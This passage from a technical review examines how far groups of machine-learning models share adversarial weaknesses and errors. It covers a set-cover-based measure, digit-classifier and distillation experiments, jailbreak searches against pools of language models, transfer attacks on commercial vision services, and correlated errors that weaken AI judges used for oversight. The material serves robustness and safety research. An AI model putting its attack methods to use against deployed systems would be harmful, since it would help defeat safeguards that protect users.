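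The definition sets SAR to 1 when no set of inputs reaches the target, so a pool in which one input fools 16 models but the target is out of reach scores higher than a pool whose models share no weaknesses. An average SAR therefore reflects both how much the models' weaknesses overlap and how often too many models have no weakness within the budget. Suppose two inputs are enough on 80% of images and the target is out of reach on the other 20%. The average is 0.28, and 0.20 of it comes from the images where the target is out of reach.

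SAR also depends on the size of the pool. If one input fools every model, SAR is 0.05 in a pool of 20 but 0.17 in a pool of six, so SAR values are directly comparable only between pools of the same size.

The measure suits a population of separate products better than an ensemble. An ensemble's members all receive the same input, so two inputs that each fool half the members don't defeat an ensemble that requires unanimity. Perdomo and Singer earlier studied an intermediate case in which the defender picks one classifier at random and the attacker picks one of several perturbations at random. With their five linear MNIST classifiers, the best single perturbation left at least one classifier right on 30% of images. When the attacker picked at random among several perturbations of the same size, the most accurate classifier for each image was right only 16.8% of the time on average.

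### Set cover and the greedy estimate

Finding the fewest inputs that together fool every model is a version of the set cover problem from computer science, which is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are models, and each altered image corresponds to the set of models it fools. If the inputs need to fool only a certain share of the models, the problem is called partial set cover.

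The usual method is greedy. *On Approximating Partial Set Cover and Generalizations* (2019) describes an algorithm that repeatedly picks the set that covers the most new items relative to its weight, and stops when it has covered enough. This can use more sets than necessary. Suppose one input fools models 1, 2 and 3, another fools 4, 5 and 6, and a third fools 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method picks the third input first because it fools four models. It must then add both other inputs to cover models 3 and 6, so it uses three inputs when the first two would have been enough.

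Nobody has a list of the sets for neural networks, because there are far too many possible images and a researcher has to find and test an image to learn which models it fools. Even one greedy step can be hard. Perdomo and Singer proved that finding the best perturbation is NP-hard when the number of classifiers can grow with the size of the input, even if all the classifiers are linear and choose between only two classes. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.

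Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a joint attack in place of the perfect greedy step:

1. Attack all the models that no earlier input has fooled.
2. If the resulting image fools any of them, keep it and remove those models from the target list.
3. If it fools none, attack one remaining model on its own, and set that model aside if this fails too.
4. Stop when the kept images have fooled τ models. If the target list runs out first, record a SAR of 1.

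Let $\hat k$ be the number of images kept and $k^\star$ the smallest number that would have been enough. Since the kept images reach the target, $\hat k$ is at least $k^\star$. To bound how much larger it can be, the researchers define α as the quality of the joint attack. An attack with α = 0.5 always fools at least half as many of the remaining models as the best possible input would.

The proof follows the number of models still needed, $r$. The $k^\star$ best inputs would together fool at least $r$ of the remaining models, so at least one of them fools $r/k^\star$ or more. The attack's own input fools at least $\alpha r / k^\star$. Each round therefore multiplies the number still needed by at most $1 - \alpha/k^\star$, and after $t$ rounds it is below $\tau e^{-\alpha t/k^\star}$. Once this expression is 1 or less, no models remain to be fooled, because the number needed is a whole number.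 Solving for $t$ and rounding up gives

$$k^\star \;\le\; \hat k \;\le\; \left(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\right) k^\star$$

For τ = 17, the factor in brackets is about 3.8 with a perfect attack (α = 1) and 6.7 with α = 0.5. The formula gives a loose upper limit when the numbers are small. If two inputs are enough and the attack is perfect, each round at least halves the number still needed, from 17 to 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The greedy method then uses at most five inputs, while the formula's limit is seven.

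*Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) recounts that, for a set cover problem with Q items, the greedy method stays within a factor of 1 + ln Q of the optimum, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor substantially below ln Q unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The weak point is α, because measuring it would require knowing the best possible input, which is the attack's target. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add that no efficient attack can guarantee any α above zero for every network, because such an attack would also solve the NP-hard problem of verifying neural networks. They present the theorem as a guide to when the method works well, not as a certificate for a particular estimate.

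On very small networks, an exact verifier can at least show that an attack is poor. Whenever the gradient attacks of Amir and colleagues missed an input that fooled both networks of a pair, the attacks fooled at most one of the two, so α was at most 0.5.

A weak attack and a wasteful greedy choice both push the estimate upwards. A low SAR estimate is therefore strong evidence of shared weaknesses, and anyone can check it by running the kept images through the models. A high estimate may only mean that the search was poor, though certificates could settle some of these cases. For example, in a pool of 20 with a target of 17, proofs that four models are robust around an image would show that its SAR is 1.

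### Three pools of digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained three increasingly diverse pools of 20 MNIST classifiers each. Each pool after the first keeps the previous pool's sources of variation and adds more.

| Pool | Networks | What varies between them | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | 20 fully connected, with one hidden layer of 256 units | random starting weights | 98.0% |
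| Medium diversity | the same design | also the sample of training images, random distortions of those images, and the training settings | 98.3% |
| High diversity | 16 convolutional and 4 fully connected | also the architecture | 99.2% |

The convolutional networks in the last pool comprise six with two layers, six with three layers, and four other variants.

The joint attack was PGD on the average loss of the remaining models. It took 40 steps from each of three random starting points, with each step one sixteenth of the ℓ∞ budget. It kept the final image from the start that reached the highest average loss. The researchers repeated the estimate for several budgets and for targets covering different shares of the pool.

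At a budget of 0.05, the high-diversity pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR remained the highest as the budget grew. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that SAR rises with pool diversity.

### Other explanations for the gap

Besides being more diverse than the others, the high-diversity pool is the only one with convolutional networks, which tend to be harder to fool individually. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, attacked four MNIST networks separately with one-step FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The fully connected network kept 19% accuracy, while the three convolutional networks kept between 51% and 63%.

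To fool 17 of the 20 networks in the high-diversity pool, an attacker must fool at least 13 of the 16 convolutional networks, even if all four fully connected ones fail. If any four convolutional networks resist every input near an image, the image's SAR is 1, however similar the networks' weaknesses are elsewhere. This could happen on many images at a budget of 0.05, a quarter of Wang and colleagues' budget. If so, the pool's high SAR might come largely from robust networks.

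Testing a pool of 20 copies of one convolutional design, differing only in their starting weights, would help separate these explanations. If its SAR were as high as the mixed pool's, variety of architecture would not be the reason. It would also help to report how often the target could not be reached, alongside the average number of inputs for the remaining images. The low- and medium-diversity pools already share one architecture, so comparing them is a cleaner test of the effect of varied training.

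The high-diversity pool is also more accurate, with fewer than half as many errors per model as either of the other pools. This may make the other pools look easier to fool, because any changed prediction counts as a failure here. Images that a model misclassifies often lie near its decision boundary, where a small perturbation can change the prediction. But all three pools misclassify too few images for this to explain a large gap.

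The attack may work less well on varied models. When an attack adds up the models' losses, their gradients can cancel, as Yu and colleagues found for ensembles trained to be diverse. Models that are easy to fool can also dominate the average loss. When Wang and colleagues attacked the average loss of their four MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the attack reduced the two networks that were easiest to fool to about 1% accuracy or less but left the other two at 41% and 35%. It fooled all four on 48.17% of images.

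Their alternative changes the models' weights during the search. Let $F_i(x')$ be the attacker's loss for model $i$, which is high while that model still resists the altered image. With $K$ models and weights $w_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1, the attack solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(x') - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(w_i - \frac1K\right)^2$$

The search alternates between a step that changes the image and a step that moves weight towards the models that are hardest to fool. The second term keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. Without it, all the weight would go to the hardest model, and the search could become unstable as the hardest model changed. A very large γ gives the plain average.

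With this change, one input fooled all four networks on 90.16% of images. The networks, the budget and the number of steps were the same. If two inputs were enough on all the other images, the average number needed to fool all four networks would be 1.52 with the first attack and 1.10 with the second, so the poorer search alone would raise the SAR estimate by 38%.

A similar gap appeared on photographs. When Perdomo and Singer attacked the averaged outputs of five ImageNet networks, they fooled all five on 45 of 100 photographs. A search whose loss ignored networks that were already wrong fooled all five on 64, although the two searches also used different update rules.

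Averaging is sometimes the better choice. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) tested several attacks on a four-model ensemble and found that using the mean loss worked better than using the maximum loss, and that limiting each model's loss weakened the attack. But those attacks aimed to make the ensemble wrong, which doesn't require fooling every member. The result also fits the instability that Wang and colleagues tried to avoid by keeping the weights from becoming too unequal.

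The procedure for estimating SAR limits the effect of the poor search, because it attacks any models that survive the first input again, without the ones already fooled. The poor search then leads to extra inputs rather than missing those models altogether. Wang and colleagues also found that their method gained most on MNIST at budgets between 0.15 and 0.25, so averaging may explain less of the gap at 0.05, where the gap was most striking, than at larger budgets.

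The attack keeps the starting point with the highest average loss, which is another source of error. Suppose two models remain, and one start ends with losses of 10 and 0.1 while another ends with losses of 3 and 3. The attack keeps the first start because its average is higher, at 5.05, but a loss of 0.1 means that the second model still gives its original answer a probability of about 90%. The other start fools both models, because a loss of 3 means a probability of about 5%, so another digit must have a higher one. An easy fix is to choose the start that fools the most models.

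Finally, the researchers trained only one pool at each level of diversity. Pools built the same way can differ considerably, as the two groups of networks in Amir and colleagues' experiment did. Training several pools at each level would show whether the SAR gap is larger than this variation.

### Twenty students of one teacher

The second MNIST experiment was about distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to pass on a strong model's abilities cheaply. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues wanted to know whether students of the same teacher also acquire the same weaknesses.

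The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and used it as a teacher to label 240,000 further images of handwritten digits. The 20 models of the high-diversity pool then continued training on those labels. The researchers measured SAR on 1,000 random MNIST test images at several stages, with a target of 85% of the pool.

SAR fell substantially, but the models showed no noticeable loss of individual robustness. Individual attack success is therefore a poor substitute for SAR, because it can stay level while an attacker needs fewer inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues go further and attribute the fall to the shared teacher, calling the result a "vulnerability monoculture".

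This can happen in two ways. An input that used to fool a few models may now fool many, which is the change SAR is meant to detect. Or the models may have become vulnerable near the same images without sharing any fooling inputs. Suppose that at first an attacker can fool half of the 20 models near every image. The individual success rate is 50%, the attacker can never reach the target of 17, and SAR is 1. Later, the attacker can fool all 20 models near half of the images and none near the rest. The individual success rate is still 50%. Even if every model needs its own input, SAR is now 0.85 on half of the images and 1 on the rest, so the average falls to 0.925.

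It is unclear whether the teacher caused the fall. The 20 models first learned from different samples of the MNIST training images, and during distillation they all trained on the same 240,000 additional images. Distillation therefore introduced more training, shared images and a shared teacher at once. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compare the students only with the same models before distillation, and report no control group that trained on the same images without the teacher.

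The images come from EMNIST, which Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) built from a large American collection of handwriting. Every digit has its own label, so a control was available. Training copies of the 20 models on those labels, for the same number of steps, would show how much SAR falls without a teacher. Giving each student a different teacher would then show whether sharing a teacher matters.

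The control matters even more because the teacher's labels were probably almost the same as the originals. If the teacher misread 0.5% of the new images, as it did on MNIST, only about 1,200 of the 240,000 labels would differ. A student trained only on the teacher's chosen digits would learn little more about the teacher than it could from the original labels. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for all ten digits could learn more, but the paper describes the images only as labelled with the teacher's predictions.

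The new images may also overlap with the MNIST test set. MNIST and EMNIST draw on the same collection of 402,953 handwritten digits, and Cohen and colleagues mixed its original training and test portions before making a new random split. If their selection was close to random, about 60% of the MNIST test digits are also among the 240,000 training images, rendered slightly differently. All 20 students would then have been trained on many of the digits that the researchers later attacked, which could make them behave more alike near those digits, with or without a teacher.

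*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) uses controls that the digit experiment lacks. In one test, the teacher was a small text model that had learned to write "tha" instead of "the". The researchers compared its students with models trained without a teacher and with students of a random teacher. The flawed teacher's students picked up the error, and more often when training gave the teacher's outputs more weight. This is good evidence that a teacher can pass on a flaw. But this flaw was visible in the teacher's outputs on ordinary text, whereas a digit classifier's adversarial weaknesses barely show in the labels it gives to ordinary digits.

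### From digits to language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then applied the same measure to language models. They sent each pool harmful requests and searched for altered versions that would make the models comply. They counted a model as fooled when an automated judge classified its answer as harmful.

One pool had six models, five from the Qwen family and one Llama. The other had eight models from five developers. The researchers trained both pools further on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of inputs needed over 100 requests. Its figures for the half-pool targets are the published SAR values multiplied by the pool size.

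| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all fooled | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, half fooled | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, all fooled | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, half fooled | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The first teacher lowered the number of inputs needed to fool all the models by about 6% in the pool of six and 25% in the pool of eight. The second teacher lowered it by a further 44% in the pool of six and 6% in the pool of eight. Neither teacher had the larger effect in both pools. Because Opus was always the second teacher, the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of the order.

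A change in one model could account for the 6% fall. When the target is to fool every model, a single model that can't be fooled makes the target unreachable, and the stated rule then counts the request as needing six inputs. Suppose further training made the most resistant model easier to fool, so that one request in ten went from unreachable to needing two inputs. The average would fall by 0.4, more than twice the observed 0.186, without any change in the overlap between the other five models. The half-pool target is less sensitive to one model, and for that target the first teacher made almost no difference in the pool of six. In the pool of eight, however, the number of inputs fell by 27% even for the half-pool target, so one resistant model can't be the whole explanation.

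SAR can also fall when individual models become easier to fool. In a third pool of ten smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, SAR at a target of 85% fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier in training, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take as a sign that shared risk shows up sooner in SAR. But the two percentages measure different things, and a small loss of individual robustness can produce a larger fall in SAR if it makes the target reachable on many requests.

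The six original models in the first pool appear to be base models, which had no safety training. Some may have failed to give harmful answers because they followed instructions poorly, not because they refused. Training on a capable teacher's outputs could make them answer more competently, which the judge would record as a loss of robustness. As with the digits, a control group trained on similar material from other sources would help separate this gain in competence from the effect of a shared teacher.

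The digit experiment supports the language-model claim by showing that SAR can fall while individual robustness holds, in a setting where researchers have full gradients and can test 1,000 images. The language-model results alone show this less clearly because individual robustness fell too. But the digit experiment doesn't provide the missing control, since its own fall in SAR might come from shared training images. Researchers also can't use it to predict the size of the effect in language models, where a teacher provides long passages of text instead of one of ten labels and a failure is a harmful answer instead of any changed prediction.

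## Measurements on commercial and safety-critical systems

Researchers who test a commercial service can usually only send inputs and record the answers. With this access, they can measure joint failure rates or try adversarial examples made against other models, but they can't run white-box attacks or compute certificates, which require access to the models themselves.

### Attacks on commercial image services

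Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Adversarial examples made against one network fooled each of the others between 61% and 95% of the time.

Attacking several networks at once worked better. When the researchers left out the deepest ResNet and attacked the other four, all 100 resulting images fooled all five networks. The root mean square change averaged about 7% of the brightness range. Megyeri and colleagues later fooled six ImageNet networks at once with changes below 1%.

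The loss gradients of the five networks were nearly orthogonal for most images, which is what the GAL training method aims for, but one image still fooled all five networks.

Liu and colleagues then sent 400 adversarial images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose models and training data they didn't know. They designed half of the images to get a particular wrong label, such as "window screen" for a viaduct, and judged the service's answers to these 200 by eye.

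| Images made against | Labels unrelated to the picture | Labels close to the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

Most of Clarifai's mistakes were therefore not the ones the attacker wanted. A system that accepted an answer only when Clarifai and a local network agreed would probably have rejected most of these images. The two rows also differ in perturbation size, which averaged about 9% of the brightness range for VGG-16 and 12% for the four networks, so the number of source networks may not explain the whole difference in results.

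Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran a much larger test on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They combined different source networks, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings, and made 36,000 adversarial images from 200 photographs of ten kinds of object. MNIST would not have worked here because Amazon's service labelled a handwritten zero "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", which is correct but doesn't identify the digit.

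The services return several labels, each with a confidence score. Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each kind of object and ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two. The table gives averages over the settings that used ResNets as source networks.

| Service | No acceptable label returned | Source network's wrong label returned |
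|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Aliyun's second figure can exceed its first because a service can return the right label and the wrong one together. The first column also includes any photographs that a service would have missed without an attack. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these figures because the figures depend on the chosen objects and the hand-made lists.

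All four services received the same images, so on average at most 6.4% of the images can have fooled all four. Multiplying the four rates gives about 0.02%. The separate rates don't show where between 0% and 6.4% the true share lies.

These averages apply to an attacker who picks a setting at random. Mao and colleagues also fitted a regression to attacks made against VGG networks. For VGG-16 and the one-step FGSM attack, its coefficients add up to a predicted success rate of about 45% against Google and 29% against Amazon. The companies keep updating their services, so these rates may no longer hold.

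### Laboratory findings that did not carry over

Some earlier findings held for these services. FGSM transferred better than PGD, and DeepFool and C&W were among the worst. DeepFool and C&W also transferred worst in Liao and colleagues' tests on digits, but PGD beat FGSM there by 16 percentage points. An experimenter who chose between FGSM and PGD based on the MNIST result would have picked the weaker attack for these services.

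Other earlier findings did not hold up. Earlier work had recommended simple source networks, but among VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, the 16-layer one did best by about 8 percentage points and the other three were about equal. Earlier work had also found that examples made against VGG networks transferred far better than others, but no family of networks dominated in the commercial tests. Pushing the wrong label's raw score further above the runner-up's did not reliably help, and the gap between the two labels' probabilities predicted success better.

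Starting from a network already trained on all of ImageNet lowered the first kind of success in the table by about 2 percentage points and raised the second by about 2. An attacker therefore can't rely on one measure of similarity between source and target to predict both.

The ℓ2 size of the perturbation correlated with the rate of missing labels at more than 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for the ℓ∞ size. To test this, Mao and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, repeating this up to 1,000 times until a pattern fooled the source network. These patterns use no gradients, yet they fooled Google on 39.1% of images, Baidu on 36.7%, Aliyun on 25.4% and Amazon on 16.5%. All four rates are well above the averages in the table.

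Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be sensitivity to heavy noise. Szegedy and colleagues could rule this out on MNIST because random noise caused no errors in their two networks. The commercial test would need a similar control, using noise that the researchers had not selected for fooling another network.

### Inputs that every service gets wrong

Ordinary errors are easier to compare across services. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-year audit of commercial services that recognise speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text. For each of eleven datasets, the audit recorded the answers of three services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Toups and colleagues call it a systemic failure when all three get an input wrong, because the person whose voice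 or face produced it has no working product to switch to.

The table shows six of the datasets. The last two columns follow from the published error rates.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Share of the best service's errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 59% |
| Spoken digits (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.001% | about 13% |
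| Facial expressions (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 42% |
| Facial expressions (EXPW) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 67% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 32% |
| Customer reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 59% |

On all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than independent services would. The ratio ranges from about 3 to more than 200, mostly because the error rates differ so much. The last column is easier to compare with the digit results. Doran and Reif's pairs of similar accuracy shared 57% to 69% of the better network's errors, and Machida's three algorithms shared 61%. Several of the commercial figures are close to these, but others are much lower, so the MNIST figure would be a poor guess for any particular service.

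Individual services improved during the audit, but they fixed relatively few of their errors on inputs that every service got wrong. Such inputs made up 27% of the errors that an improving service could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. Amazon's service made 303 fewer errors on the WAIMAI reviews in 2021 than in 2020. It fixed its errors on 78 reviews that the other two services also got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that they got wrong, so the number of systemic failures stayed the same.

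Difficult inputs probably explain part of the overlap. In FER+, ten people labelled each face, and the services failed together more often on faces that the people disagreed about. But all three services also failed on some faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way. Toups and colleagues then fitted a model with only two levels of difficulty, much like Eckhardt and Lee's. To match the data, about a quarter of the inputs would have to be about 3.5 times as error-prone as average. If the services failed independently within each level, their joint failure rate would be

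$$\tfrac14 \times 3.5^3 + \tfrac34 \times \left(\tfrac16\right)^3 \approx 10.7$$

times the independence baseline. (The remaining inputs must be a sixth as error-prone as average to keep each service's overall error rate the same.) Toups and colleagues regard a split this extreme as a sign that difficulty is only part of the explanation. Shared training data or components could be another part, but the companies disclose too little for anyone to check.

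### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Three studies from 2025 measured shared errors in language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
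|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

This measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and doesn't count how often both are wrong. For Doran and Reif's first pair, the corresponding figure is 19 out of 25, or 76%, compared with 11% if the models chose at random among the nine wrong digits. The two digit classifiers in that pair therefore agreed on their mistakes more often than the language models did.

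Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. A Google model and one from Writer, another company, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

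Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key may also matter, because two models that both answer correctly when the key is wrong count as making the same mistake. Strong models make fewer real mistakes, so these questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors and could produce some of the trend with accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models to rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if each firm had ranked applicants independently and at random. Accurate models should also agree on who is unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were errors.

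Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_{\text{observed}} - A_{\text{expected}}}{1 - A_{\text{expected}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{observed}}$ is how often two models give the same answer, and $A_{\text{expected}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. Suppose two models each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly. Independent models would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/9, or 64.4%. If these two agree on 82%, κ is about 0.49.

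Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. The models came from the same HuggingFace leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies do not independently confirm the trend. The similarity measure, CAPA, also counts agreement on right answers, so variation in question difficulty can raise it. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend.

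Nine models also acted as judges, marking the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The marks had an average correlation of 0.84 with the similarity between the judge and the model it marked, and correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. A second model is therefore a weaker check than its accuracy suggests, because it tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

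In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), working for insurers, measured correlations between models' errors on house prices, four image datasets including MNIST, and four text datasets. On house prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and the correlations for a random forest and two other methods exceeded 0.7, the level they treat as strong. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. Error correlations were more widespread among eight language models trained further on the same financial news than among the image models.

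The models in that last comparison differ in several ways. The image models ranged from logistic regression to convolutional networks and were trained on 2,000 images, while all eight language models were large transformers pretrained on vast amounts of text. For classifiers, Li and colleagues also used a coefficient, $\phi_K$, that can't replace ρ in the correlation identity.

Evidence from November 2026 points the same way but disagrees about families of models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.591 on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. With a correlation that high, averaging 30 answers reduces error only as much as averaging

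$$\frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.591} \approx 1.65$$

independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others, whereas Kim and colleagues had found a company effect with a much larger set of models and a different kind of question.

All of these figures describe ordinary errors. The closest evidence on deliberate attacks against groups of language models comes from the SAR experiments of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the safeguards developers stack around a single language model don't fail independently either.

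### Two driving models that fail without agreeing

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) used disagreement between two vision models to detect attacks on a car's camera. One model performs object detection, drawing a labelled box around each object, and the other performs instance segmentation, marking each object's pixels. In N-version object detection, by contrast, all the models perform the same task.

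A box and a marked region match if they overlap enough and have the same label. If the detector reports $n_d$ objects, the segmentation model reports $n_s$, and $c$ of them match, then the consistency score simplifies to

$$C = \frac{2c}{n_d + n_s}$$

An image with ten boxes, eight marked regions and six matches would score 0.67. The system raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

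The researchers attacked 1,000 driving scenes with 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives results for one pair of models. It reports accuracy as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a model finds the right objects in the right places.

| Attack | Detection accuracy | Segmentation accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
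| On detection only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint attack on both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Joint attack that also rewards agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The joint attack succeeded almost completely by the usual definition of joint vulnerability, because it made both models useless. But the models detected different false objects and missed different real ones, so the disagreement between their outputs still looked suspicious. An ensemble that requires digit classifiers to agree also catches attacks through disagreement, but models can disagree in many more ways about a street scene than about ten digits. To stay hidden, an attacker has to make both models report the same false objects, with the same labels, in the same places.

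Comparing two models' outputs exposed attacks most reliably when the models were similar. Attacks transferred well between a detector and a segmentation model that shared a ResNet-50 feature extractor, but the two models' errors differed so much that the system flagged the attacks almost perfectly. When the models were less similar, an attack on one often barely affected the other, and the system flagged attacks somewhat less reliably. High transfer therefore strengthened this defence, although it would weaken a system that needs at least one correct model.

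When the attacker tried to avoid detection (last row of the table), consistency rose and both models' performance recovered slightly. In the most evasive version tested, an attacked image still scored lower than a random clean one about 95% of the time. That may not be reliable enough for a car, because at 20 frames per second, a false alarm on 1% of clean frames would mean one every five seconds.

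A better attack might also do more damage. Chen and colleagues' attack rewarded agreement between the models' preliminary proposals, but their alarm compares the final detected objects, and they acknowledge that the attack's loss function could be improved. The history of diverse ensembles gives reason for caution when the designers of a defence also design the attacks on it. Even if the alarm detects that both models are wrong, the car still needs another sensor or a safe way to stop.

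### What deployment adds to the problem

Deployed systems differ from classifiers tested on a digit benchmark in ways that can make several models more or less likely to fail on the same input. Some of these differences matter only for attacks, while others also affect ordinary errors.

Keeping a model secret makes inputs that fool it harder to find but doesn't remove them. Liu and colleagues fooled all five of their ImageNet networks on every test image, whereas Mao and colleagues' average setting fooled no commercial service on more than 23.2% of images. Secrecy may also make products more likely to fail together on ordinary inputs, because buyers can't tell whether two products share data or components.

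Preprocessing probably makes attacks harder if the attacker doesn't know the steps. On MNIST, models trained on blurred or compressed images withstood transferred attacks somewhat better than models trained on flipped or shifted ones. The commercial tests can't show the effect of preprocessing separately, because they measured each service as a whole.

Query limits prevent attackers from refining an image against the service itself. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) notes that attackers who can send test inputs can optimise directly against an unknown model without using gradients. Limits do little against transfer, which needs no test queries, so the rates that Mao and colleagues measured are possible even under a strict limit.

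Fooling several models at once seems harder when a camera has to capture the altered input, though the evidence is thin. Chen and colleagues printed an altered stop sign and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still recognised it. The attack had targeted only the detector, so the test doesn't show whether one printed sign could fool both. For ordinary errors, a shared camera could make models fail together more often, since dirt or glare affects the input to all of them.

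The rate of joint failure can vary greatly with the inputs. The same three companies' speech services all failed on 0.2% of the recordings in one of two sets of spoken digits and on 12.9% in the other. Software updates protect against joint failure less than their accuracy gains suggest, because the audited services mostly improved on inputs that the other services already handled.

Human review lowers joint failure when people catch what the models miss, but people may find the same inputs hard. Toups and colleagues compared two skin-lesion models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 photographs. The dermatologists' outcomes overlapped even more than the models' did. Where both dermatologists were right, the two models failed together about as often as independent models would. Where both dermatologists were wrong, the models' outcomes still overlapped more than independent models'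 would, and a human check would have helped least there.

**When some errors do more harm than others**, an average rate can be misleading, though unequal harm doesn't consistently make joint failure more or less common. When Mao and colleagues attacked gender classification, Baidu misclassified 11.7% of the men and 6.9% of the women, while Aliyun misclassified 4.9% of the men and 8.2% of the women. In the skin-lesion data, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. Designers can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. A driving system that brakes whenever either model reports a pedestrian will miss a pedestrian only if both models do, but it will brake unnecessarily whenever either model reports one who isn't there.
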